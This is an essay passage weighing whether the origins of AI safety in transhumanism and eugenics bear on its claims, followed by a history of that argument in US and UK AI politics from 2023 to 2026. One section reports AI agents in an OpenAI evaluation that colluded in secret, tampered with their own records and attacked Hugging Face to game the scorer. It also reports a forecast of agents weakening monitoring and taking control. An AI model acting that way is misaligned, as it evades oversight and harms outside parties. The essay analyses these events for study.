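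The main arguments about dangerous AI do not require *g* either. I. J. Good's argument assumes only a machine that is better than people at designing machines. Yudkowsky's scale of intelligence does rank people, with a village idiot below Einstein, but he put the two almost at the same point to show that the differences between people are small compared with those that might separate us from a machine.

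### An email and a paragraph

Bostrom sent his racist email to the Extropians' list in 1996, when he was a student in London, in a thread about offensive ways of communicating. The Daily Beast's *Nick Bostrom, Oxford Philosopher, Admits Writing Racist N-Word Email* reports that he wrote that "Blacks are more stupid than whites" and that he believed this. According to the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, he added that he would not have much success with most people if he spoke like that, because they would hear it as hatred. He used a racial slur to make the point.

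In his apology Bostrom called the email disgusting and said he had first apologised for it within 24 hours. He wrote that it did not represent his views "then or now", which is hard to reconcile with his statement in the email that he thought the sentence was true. He blamed unequal education, nutrition and health care for some differences in cognitive ability, and left it to experts to debate whether genes also contributed to differences between groups. For some readers, the apology's passage on eugenics made matters worse. *Does EA understand how to apologize for things?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that a sincere apology does not include an unrelated tangent about eugenics.

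The email is strong evidence that Bostrom held a belief about race and intelligence that many eugenicists had also held, but weak evidence about where he got it. Another forum post, *Linkpost*, points out that if he wrote the email in 1996, the controversy over *The Bell Curve* had only recently passed its height. He could have picked up the belief from newspapers rather than from transhumanism. Other Extropians' replies to him would be a better guide to what they thought.

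The other passage critics cite is in Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, where he lists "dysgenic" pressures among the ways humanity might fail to reach its potential. He wrote that in some places people with greater intellectual achievements seemed to have fewer children, and suggested that if this continued for long enough, humanity might evolve into a more fertile and less intelligent species. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* notes that critics have called this concern eugenicist.

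British eugenicists of the 1920s and 1930s had the same fear and used the word "dysgenic," so the idea very probably came down from them, whether or not Bostrom knew their work. But he raised it mostly to dismiss it. He pointed out that IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century, and that natural evolution was much too slow to matter before other developments overtook it. His other reason not to worry was a form of liberal eugenics, since he expected that parents would soon be able to choose genes associated with intelligence. He proposed no limits on who could have children, and nothing he says about AI in the paper depends on the passage.

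### The same test for statistics

If borrowing from eugenicists were enough to condemn a field, it would also condemn machine learning. Galton developed regression, a method of predicting one quantity from another, partly by comparing the heights of parents and their adult children. Karl Pearson, who ran the eugenics laboratory Galton funded, developed the standard measure of correlation. R. A. Fisher developed maximum likelihood, which underlies much of the training of modern language models. Students have long trained their first classifier on measurements of iris flowers that the botanist Edgar Anderson made and Fisher published in the *Annals of Eugenics*.

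Pearson and Fisher took eugenics seriously. In *The Cavendish Lecture*, Pearson (1912) argued that everyone born had a right to live, but not necessarily to reproduce. He described his laboratory's principle as "better-not-born". Fisher's views on eugenics and race still trouble scientists enough that Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues (2021) devoted an article to them, *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*.

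Critics of AI safety have a good answer to the objection that statistics also has roots in eugenics. People can use a statistical tool such as the correlation coefficient to expose racial discrimination as easily as to defend it, but the aim of improving human beings is harder to separate from its history. If critics rely on this answer, they have to show which eugenic aims AI safety still has, and the wish to prevent human extinction is not obviously one of them.

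Other critics accept that the problem extends well beyond AI safety. In *Predatory Data* (2025), Anita Say Chan links the eugenicists' methods of collecting data and making predictions to those of today's technology companies. If Chan is right, eugenics is part of the whole industry's background, so it cannot explain what distinguishes safety researchers from their colleagues.

People in a field with this history could also challenge its assumptions. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, whose 1923 essay *Daedalus* features prominently in Bostrom's history, was involved in eugenics. But according to *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*, he argued in 1924 that nobody could know without investigation how far heredity explained mental differences between social classes. He later became president of the society for British geneticists.

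### What Silva and Oduro measured

Silva and Oduro use the eugenic lineage to explain what safety researchers study now. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as if he were humanity in general. Before presenting their results, they state three expectations and describe what findings would contradict them.

Safety papers made up 6.4% of the conferences' output by 2025, the year they overtook ethics papers. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, six of them incidentally, and none of the eight named Black communities. About 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

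The count of eight depends partly on how Silva and Oduro sorted the papers. Their rules put studies of social bias in language models under ethics, unless the study treated bias mainly as a safety problem, so many papers about race could not have counted as safety. They acknowledge this and offer other evidence. Among 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, a common safety measure, harmed speakers of African American English, but even these papers described the problem as one of ethics.

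This is good evidence that published safety research rarely deals with racial harm, but it does not establish why. Safety researchers may leave the subject to colleagues in ethics, who have their own conferences. They may also think extinction is more urgent, as does the physicist Max Tegmark, who told an interviewer that once we are all extinct, the other issues "cease to even matter". That judgment may be wrong or callous, but someone can reach it without any belief about heredity.

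Another possibility is that machine-learning researchers seldom write about people at all. Silva and Oduro did not check how often ordinary machine-learning papers mention race, so nobody can tell from their figures whether safety papers are unusual. Even among the ethics papers, fewer than 2% named Black communities.

One of their findings also fits badly with the lineage explanation. If transhumanist ideas had determined what the field studies, many of its papers should be mainly about catastrophic risks, but hardly any are. Some company policies don't fit the explanation either. Most safety frameworks leave out discrimination, but NVIDIA's includes "unlawful discrimination at scale" and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes.

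### Evidence of transmission

Dunér warns historians against finding "similarities rather than correlations" when they look for early transhumanists in figures such as Francis Bacon and René Descartes. Bostrom risks this when he begins his history with Gilgamesh and goes on to the Renaissance, as do critics who infer that the Extropians' ideas descend from Huxley's because both wanted better humans.

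Archival records could settle some of this. Letters or notes might show that Max More had read Huxley's essay before he published his own definition of transhumanism in 1990. The Extropians list's surviving messages are searchable, so someone could count how often subscribers cited Galton, Pearson or Huxley and check whether they agreed with them. Grant records might reveal money from the Pioneer Fund, an American foundation known for funding research on race and intelligence. Drafts of the 2002 paper might show where Bostrom found his claim about fertility.

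Showing that eugenic values influenced safety research would take more evidence than this. Silva and Oduro plan to release their data, which a historian could use to compare safety researchers who came from transhumanist or rationalist circles with those who came from ordinary machine learning. The comparison would have to match papers on similar subjects, since researchers studying a model's internal workings have less reason to mention race than those studying harmful answers. If the researchers from transhumanist or rationalist circles ignored racial harm much more often, that would give real support to the explanation from intellectual lineage. If both groups ignored it equally, the habits of machine-learning research would be a more likely cause.

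## Does a field's origin bear on whether its claims are true?

Suppose a historian found letters proving that Max More took his idea of transhumanism from Julian Huxley. The letters would change our account of the Extropians' history, but they would not be evidence about whether people can control a superintelligent machine, which depends on what the machine can do and how people build it.

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from. "Genetic" here refers to origins. In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan (2019) credits the term to Ernest Nagel and Morris Cohen, who used it in 1934. In a 1938 book, the German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach separated the question of how someone arrived at a theory from the question of whether there is good reason to accept it. He seems to have wanted to answer the Nazis, who condemned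 theories of "Jewish origin", including his own. He wrote the book in Istanbul, where he had fled after losing his post in Berlin.

Praising a claim for its origin can be as much of a mistake as condemning it on the same grounds. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that voters want it, though the position may still be right. If the politician had lost donations by taking it, we might admire the courage, but the position could still be wrong.

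### When the source matters

The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* explains that origins matter more for testimony than for arguments. A liar can give a valid argument even though their word deserves little credit. A reader can examine the steps of I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion without knowing who Good was. Someone who cannot follow the steps but believes the conclusion because Good was a brilliant statistician is relying on testimony.

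The rationalists have made a similar point themselves. *The Genetic Fallacy*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. We trust its moves because we know how its program searches for them, even if we cannot judge the position on the board.

A reliable source is a reason to believe a claim, but learning that a claim came from an unreliable source is seldom a reason to think it false. Klement's example is a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions and is right about half the time. To show from its origin that a belief is probably false, a critic would have to trace it to a source that is usually wrong, and such sources are rare.

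A debunking argument is meant to show that people would hold a belief whether or not it was true. Srinivasan takes an early example from the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who said that if horses could draw, they would draw gods that looked like horses. If the Greeks would have imagined humanlike gods whatever the gods looked like, then their belief is no evidence of the gods' appearance, though this does not prove the belief false.

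Debunking works better against some transhumanist beliefs than others. Many Extropians badly wanted superintelligence, and hope could have led them to expect it soon even on poor evidence. That hope does not easily explain why a few of them came to fear it. A critic who wants to debunk the fear needs another cause, such as a taste for stories about the end of the world or, by the 2020s, jobs and grants that depend on the danger being real.

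Srinivasan doubts that such arguments can show that someone lacks knowledge. Suppose a critic says that a researcher fears AI only because she spent years reading LessWrong. She replies that her fear comes from weighing the arguments there, and that bad arguments would not have persuaded her. To decide between them, we have to know whether the arguments are good, which was the original question. Debunking can also defeat itself, because the critic's standards for knowledge have a history too. Srinivasan remarks that philosophers are much more likely to accept one such standard if they trained at Oxford in recent years.

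*Vindicating Reasons* also argues that a genealogy can play a basic part in assessing a belief only if it can uncover all the reasons for holding it. People now have reasons to worry about AI that nobody on the Extropians' list had in 1996, so the history of the list is not enough to dismiss the worry.

### How much is a warning worth?

Probability makes the point about testimony more exact. The strength of a warning as evidence is its likelihood ratio:

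ratio = P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

An expert's warning multiplies the odds of danger by a ratio: the probability that the expert would warn if the danger were real, divided by the probability that they would warn if it were not. For an expert who would warn 60% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second, the ratio is 3. If the probability of danger was 10% before the warning, the odds were 1 to 9. After the warning they are 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

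| Who warns | Combined ratio | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| A group that would warn either way | 1 | 10% |
| One expert | 3 | 25% |
| One expert and someone who always repeats them | 3 | 25% |
| One expert and a second who repeats the first half the time | 4 | 31% |
| Two independent experts | 9 | 50% |

The second expert in the fourth row judges independently the other half of the time. So once the first has warned, the second will warn 80% of the time if the danger is real and 60% of the time if it is not, and this second warning multiplies the odds of danger by only 4/3. Experts who have never met can also lack independence, for example if they both relied on the same mistaken book.

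A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged. If AI safety researchers would raise the alarm whatever the facts, their alarm is evidence of neither danger nor safety. Critics are therefore mistaken if they conclude from "they would say that anyway" that there is nothing to fear.

What people say is stronger evidence when it goes against their inclinations. If members of an anxious group would warn 95% of the time when a danger is real and 80% of the time when it is not, a warning from one of them is only about 1.2 times as likely if the danger is real, so it is weak evidence. But a member saying there is no danger is four times as likely if there is none, which would lower a 10% probability of danger to less than 3%. For the same reason, a warning from an enthusiast can be stronger evidence than one from a neutral expert. Yudkowsky's change of mind in the early 2000s is better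 evidence than his later warnings, because it meant giving up a plan he had worked on for years.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ratios. Historians can help estimate them by finding out who came to the worry without transhumanist contacts, since a group of people who copied one another should count for little more than one person.

### Respectable ancestors

Defenders of AI safety sometimes argue that there must be something to worry about because so many eminent scientists have worried about intelligent machines. Klement regards this kind of argument as legitimate. It infers that a belief is true because its truth would best explain why people hold it. But a critic can then offer a better explanation. Anyone who cites Turing's authority has made the origins of the worry relevant, so they cannot accuse a critic of the genetic fallacy for replying that Turing got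 part of it from a Victorian novel.

Turing's warning carries some weight as evidence, since he understood computers better than almost anyone in 1951. But he had never seen a machine remotely like the ones he was warning about, so that weight should be modest. Reassurances to the public should be judged the same way. Arthur Samuel worked for IBM, which sold computers, and he may have been inclined to call them harmless whether or not they were.

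The British philosopher Bernard Williams asked when an idea's history can properly increase our confidence in it, and called such a history "vindicatory". According to The New Republic's *No Easy Answers*, he thought the history of science could be told as a series of arguments that one side won, whereas in the change from Europe's old monarchies to modern politics, the defenders of the old ways died out without anyone refuting them. Queloz's *Does Philosophy Have a Vindicatory History?* (2017) develops Williams's view by distinguishing histories of discovery, progress and mere change.

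By this standard, a history of AI safety would vindicate the field only if it showed people changing their minds because of arguments or evidence that bore on the truth. A list of famous forerunners doesn't show that. Yoshua Bengio's change of mind after ChatGPT fits the standard fairly well, because new evidence about AI's progress prompted it. The field's growth through grants, career advice and student groups fits badly, because those could also have attracted people to a mistaken cause.

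### What other people can check

*Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) argues that the psychological origins of religious belief would be irrelevant if we had incontrovertible direct evidence of God, but that we don't. People can check some of AI safety's claims directly but can hardly check others at all.

| Claim | How to check it | How much origins matter |
|---|---|---|
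| Some current AI agents break rules to get a better score | Logs, transcripts and repeated tests | Little, if outsiders can see the records |
| A training method makes this rarer | Compare models trained with and without it | Little |
| Future agents will hide such behaviour from investigators | Tests on current agents, then extrapolation | Somewhat |
| Superintelligent machines would take control | No direct test before they exist | A lot |
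| Preventing extinction should come before reducing present harms | Moral argument | A lot |

An incident in July 2026 provides good evidence for the first claim. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them had communicated through a store of software packages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

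Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks, but believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained the flags. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the test never made this check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

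Someone who despises transhumanism has no reason to doubt that this attack happened. Hugging Face, the victim, published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone had traced the attack to OpenAI. The disclosure described an intrusion by an autonomous AI system, which the company had reconstructed from more than 17,000 events in its own logs. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents four days later, though it had little to gain by admitting that its models had broken into another company's systems.

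The agents' motives are harder to confirm. Hugging Face's logs are independent evidence of the break-in but not of what the agents were trying to achieve. To investigate their motives, METR relied on about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI's account drew partly on METR's work, so neither report independently corroborates the other. OpenAI also set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR's investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had joined the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

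These are good reasons for caution, and they all concern the origin of the data. The origins of AI safety matter much less here, although the investigators may not have been complete outsiders to the movement. One of them, Ajeya Cotra (2026), wrote a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which the Effective Altruism Forum reposted. She reports that several of her expectations were wrong. For example, she had assumed that the agents' goal was to steal the answers, and had not expected so many of them to cooperate. Her report gives some reason to doubt that she would have found something alarming in any case, as a critic might suspect.

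### Where judgment takes over

Cotra also wrote that the incident felt "more than 50%" of the way to a full AI takeover. She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She thinks such an operation could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and eventually control its research. Governments and armies might by then depend on the company's systems.

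The transcripts cannot confirm most of this. They show that the agents cooperated and tampered with some of their own records, but nobody can measure what fraction of a takeover that amounts to. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* accepts that the agents escaped from the test, but says the incident should worry security leaders for different reasons from the ones OpenAI gave. Cotra's history with these arguments matters more to her forecast than to her account of the messages, because the forecast relied on her own judgment. Recorded Future's background is also relevant to its judgment, because it sells security intelligence.

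People may never agree on the moral priority, even if events show whether the forecast was right. Srinivasan compares two kinds of disagreement. The theologian William Paley believed that God had designed living things, but he died before Darwin was born, and Darwin's evidence would presumably have changed his mind. A sincere Catholic theologian who disagrees with Srinivasan about homosexuality may know all the same facts she does and still not be persuaded. Disagreement about how much future generations matter may be of the second kind. If so, each side, including critics who think present injustice should come first, has to believe that it was lucky in its upbringing and education.

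Values can also influence a field without making its claims false. Suppose a foundation pays for twenty studies of AI takeover and one of discrimination. All of them may be accurate, but a legislator who reads them could get a distorted idea of which harms are common. Prescott-Couch, in *Genealogy beyond Debunking*, considers how history can help us assess the value of beliefs, practices and institutions, as well as whether beliefs are justified. A historian could ask who chose the subjects of these studies and what they wanted to know.

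Srinivasan suggests asking what an idea does, and cites the historian Samuel Moyn's work on human rights as an example. Moyn argues that talk of human rights spread partly because it helped powerful states justify intervening abroad. This does not show that people have no rights. Gebru and Torres's charge that companies use the language of safety to escape accountability is the same kind of argument, and it could be true even if AI is extremely dangerous.

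A history of this kind can also count in an idea's favour. Queloz argues in *Genealogy, Evaluation, and Engineering* that tracing an idea to an important practical need can vindicate it. Williams did something similar for truthfulness, using an invented story about a simple society to explain why people need one another to be accurate and sincere, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Truth and Truthfulness*. It is easy to tell such a story about AI safety. Any society that gives important tasks to machines that work faster than its people will need a way to notice mistakes and stop them, even if nobody in it has heard of Wiener or the Extropians.

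That story supports the general aim of controlling AI, but not every priority the field inherited. Someone who learns that Bostrom's worry that humanity might never become posthuman came from transhumanism has good reason to ask whether they share the hope behind it. If they don't, they can drop that worry and still want to prevent extinction.

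## How claims about origins were used in the fight over AI regulation, 2023 to 2026

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, politicians in several countries had to decide quickly how far to regulate AI, and few of them could judge the technical arguments. Supporters of new rules cited eminent scientists. Some opponents, and some critics who wanted different rules, replied by describing where the worry about AI had come from and who was funding it.

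### 2022 and 2023: famous names and rich donors

Timnit Gebru's essay "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'" appeared in *Wired* on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt. She argued that effective altruism's billionaires were paying both for research on the dangers of general AI and for companies trying to build it, and that their money drew students and researchers away from the harm existing systems did. The essay was mainly about money and influence, and no particular law was at stake when it appeared. She and Torres later added the claim of a lineage going back to eugenics.

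In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to step in if the companies refused. Much of the letter's influence came from its signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. It was therefore embarrassing that early versions of the list mistakenly included China's president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who disagreed with the letter.

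The letter's first footnote cited, as scientific support, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models that Gebru had written with Emily Bender and others. She and her co-authors objected within days. They said the letter was based on longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology, and that it ignored people whom AI was already harming. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products did.

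No leading company paused. Reuters reported that Musk's foundation was the institute's main donor. This mattered independently of longtermism, because Musk started his own AI company that year and stood to gain if its rivals paused.

Eminent signatories had more effect in May. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no argument, so its value as evidence depended entirely on the signatories' judgment. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, who had both recently begun to expect very capable machines much sooner than before, headed the list. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic also signed.

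Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded publicly that week, and in June he announced a summit on AI safety. In September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the sentence to the European Parliament and stressed that this warning to the public came from developers and academics.

Sunak's government also linked AI safety to Alan Turing and the history of British science by holding the summit at Bletchley Park, where Turing had broken codes during the war. The choice of site was a little misleading, since Turing's known warnings about machines date from 1951, when he was working in Manchester.

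Criticism about present harm also came up during the summit. In a speech in London on its first day, Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, made the critics' strongest point without mentioning the origins of AI safety. She asked whether it was not existential for an elderly man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm.

*Politico* focused on money and staff. In September 2023 Laurie Clarke reported on people with links to effective altruism who were influencing Sunak's AI plans. In October Brendan Bordelon reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service paid the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Its main funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism. Critics feared that these advisers would favour a licensing system for advanced AI, which might protect companies with ties to the foundation.

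In December Bordelon reported that RAND, a research organisation that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Bordelon's article was useful because voters could not otherwise have known who was paying the advisers. It was weaker evidence about the merits of the rules, which people could judge without knowing who had helped draft them.

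In a June 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen described concern about AI risk as a cult, like earlier movements that expected the end of the world. He also divided supporters of regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely fear a danger, and "bootleggers", who profit from the rules. The terms come from an account of American alcohol bans, which both preachers and illegal sellers had reason to support. Andreessen thought the bootleggers in AI were company heads who wanted the government to shield them from competition, an outcome economists call regulatory capture.

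Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" followed in October. He listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas he considered enemies, so he was attacking Gebru's field as well as AI safety. He said many of these ideas derived from communism but offered no evidence of how existential risk had. Nick Bostrom's interest in existential risk came from transhumanism and philosophy, and Extropian politics was very far from communism.

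The manifesto also had its own canon, a list of "patron saints" that included John von Neumann, Ray Kurzweil and John Galt, the hero of an Ayn Rand novel. Von Neumann was an awkward choice, because he described explosive growth in the complexity of machines ten years before I. J. Good. The manifesto probably did more to unite people who already opposed regulation than to change any law. But Andreessen's firm, which invested in AI companies, began spending heavily on politics, and in 2024 he supported Donald Trump. Trump's party had promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump did so on his first day back in office.

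### 2024: a bill and an appointment

By 2024, people in the technology industry were using "effective altruist" as an accusation. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, and he returned within a week. Two of the directors had links to effective altruism, and the investor Vinod Khosla publicly blamed the board's "religion".

The next big dispute was over California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. They would also have faced liability if a model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage through certain kinds of attack.

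The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of the bill's sponsors, so opponents could present the bill as the work of effective altruists too influenced by science fiction. The other sponsors, a youth group and an organisation that campaigned on economic inequality, did not fit that description well. Supporters again relied on eminent scientists, and Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed a letter calling the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation.

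A more specific objection concerned Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety and had co-founded a company that tested the security of AI systems. Critics pointed out that a law requiring more safety checks might bring the company business. Hendrycks gave up his shares in July 2024, which removed the financial conflict but did not change how the bill had begun.

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected in his veto message that it regulated models by their size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He did not mention effective altruism. Large AI companies and several members of Congress had also lobbied against the bill, so nobody can tell how much the origin story contributed. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a much milder bill that required large developers to publish their safety frameworks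 and report serious incidents. Wiener wrote both bills, and both addressed catastrophic risk, so the idea's origins evidently did not prevent such a law from passing.

By December 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards for American industry, had set up an AI Safety Institute. That month the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee complained to the agency that AI safety research was often "self-referential" and asked how the agency would choose outside groups to fund. This was a reasonable question about method that any new field should be able to answer.

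In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that some of the agency's staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. Its anonymous sources feared that Christiano's ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. The government still appointed him head of AI safety in April.

Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", had said there might be about an even chance of disaster soon after AI reached human level. That forecast was a better reason to question him than the people he associated with, since a tester with such a strong expectation might read ambiguous results as alarming. Outside checks would have reduced that problem, whoever ran the tests.

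### 2025: Sacks and the state laws

After Trump returned to office, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the president on AI and cryptocurrency, was the most prominent person making these claims. He spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In his view, as summarised in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026), this was a network of organisations linked to effective altruism that pushed for rules that could handicap the United States against its competitors.

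In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of what AI might become. Sacks answered that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was to blame for a rush of state laws that hurt start-ups. *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026), an essay in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, quotes a post in which Sacks described the ultimate aim as "Global AI Governance", a power grab by bureaucrats and globalist institutions.

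The dispute was over whether Congress should pre-empt, or override, state AI laws with federal law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing most such laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who helped to defeat it, was mainly worried about children and about musicians whose voices AI could copy. The story about effective altruists hardly applied to people like her, who were part of the reason the ban failed. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

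Companies do sometimes ask for rules that only they can afford to follow, but SB 53, which Anthropic supported, counts against Sacks's version of the regulatory capture charge. The law's strictest duties applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it placed a heavier burden on Anthropic than on almost any start-up. Such a law could still help a company slightly if it already did what the law required and its large rivals did not.

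### Humans First and the money behind it

In 2026 the accusation began to reach Trump's own supporters. Humans First, a campaign for tighter control of AI, started out trying to unite left and right. About a month after a March meeting in a New York church hall, it relaunched as a conservative group under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally that Trump addressed on 6 January 2021. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed its letter asking him to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before their release.

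According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Humans First grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, whose early money came from Open Philanthropy and so from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Jordan Schachtel, publisher of the website *The Dossier*, said the Humans First campaign was selling conservatives an old product in a new "wrapper". Sacks shared Schachtel's article and called the campaign a power play for censorship.

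Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given the Center money for several years, that the group had already separated from the Center when she joined, and that she had taken nothing from him. She said she became involved because of reports about chatbots manipulating children. If that is true, the organisation's origin is a poor guide to why its leader supports the policy, though it is a fair reason to ask who funds the organisation now.

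The Washington Examiner also repeated a calculation by the Bull Moose Project, a group that supports Trump's "America First" politics, that the movement had spent $5.9 billion over six years. The total includes grants to non-profits and money for left-of-centre political causes, so it cannot be compared directly with what AI companies spend on lobbying.

### September 2026: "Americanism, not effective altruism"

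Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's demand to use its AI without restrictions. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, responded by mocking "defective altruism". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him accusing the effective altruism movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. His joke about the philosophy did not address the practical question of who should decide the limits on military use of AI.

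The campaign widened in September. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to "pace" the development of AI, and chip makers' shares fell sharply. On 14 September Trump called the risk from AI a hoax and claimed there was a conspiracy against AI and data centres that pleased only China. Around the same time, an X account of the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the caption "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian".

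Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, an opinion piece in Imperial College London's student newspaper, quotes the post with a stronger caption, "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country", and dates it to 16 September. But Scribner had already reported the "Americanism" slogan on the 15th, and Forlini and Futrelle give the same slogan. Mathur describes an image very like the one in their reports, so the stronger caption may be a misquotation. It may instead come from another post, because the administration was running a series of pro-AI memes with effective altruists as the enemy, as Gold (2026) reported that week in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*.

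Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, made a longer version of the argument in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026). He called effective altruism the "unseen force" in discussions of AI safety and compared its members to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and a right to make everyone else comply. Because he was drawing a comparison, Sankar needed no evidence that anyone in AI safety had learned from Lenin. The comparison also fits others who claim to know the future, including executives who want to build AI as fast as possible.

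Sankar pointed to the "overlapping institutions and fortunes" behind AI safety, but Palantir overlaps with them too through its co-founder Peter Thiel, who was one of the main early donors to the Singularity Institute. Those old donations show little about what either organisation wants today. If early funding did define a movement, Sankar's own company would be close to the source of the ideas he attacked. Palantir's military contracts are more relevant to his essay, because the company could lose business if governments restricted how armies use AI.

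The following week, a memo by a Trump political adviser outside the government began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it preferred "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". "Shrimp" refers to effective altruists' campaigns for the welfare of farmed animals. The adviser named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the movement's network, and also mentioned Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy.

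Parts of this are true. Karnofsky and Dario Amodei were discussing the Singularity Institute in 2011, and Scribner notes that *Time* magazine found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Anthropic's leaders have played these ties down. Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, and Dario has insisted that he is not a member of the movement. These statements are about what they call themselves and do little to explain the ties. The memo is wrong, however, that effective altruism built the worry about AI, which came first. The Singularity Institute opened nine years before Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, and Good's warnings are much older.

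The memo's account of Amodei's friends was also a poor explanation of the warnings that had just annoyed the White House. It didn't explain why his competitors Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also called for slower development, or account for the series of incidents beforehand in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems.

Forlini interprets the attacks as an attempt to discredit public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. They do not seem to have reduced the anxiety. A *Politico* poll found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and Forlini thinks opposition to AI may even have grown during the campaign. News of the incidents was spreading in the same weeks, so one poll cannot show what caused any increase. The attacks continued after the midterm elections. On 6 December, a month after the vote,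 the conservative site Townhall published Atwell's *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* (2026), a column that links the movement with Bankman-Fried, Anthropic and a morality driven by AI.

### The left joins in from the other side

Many left-wing writers saw the administration's campaign as a chance to explain why they, too, disliked effective altruism. Futrelle called the administration's version a conspiracy theory but thought the movement's real excesses were far worse than doom-mongering. Three days after Scribner reported the "Americanism" post, Torres (2026) described effective altruism as "a dangerous cult" in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*. Torres wrote that Anthropic was "basically an EA organization" and that selling its shares to the public would bring the movement billions of dollars.

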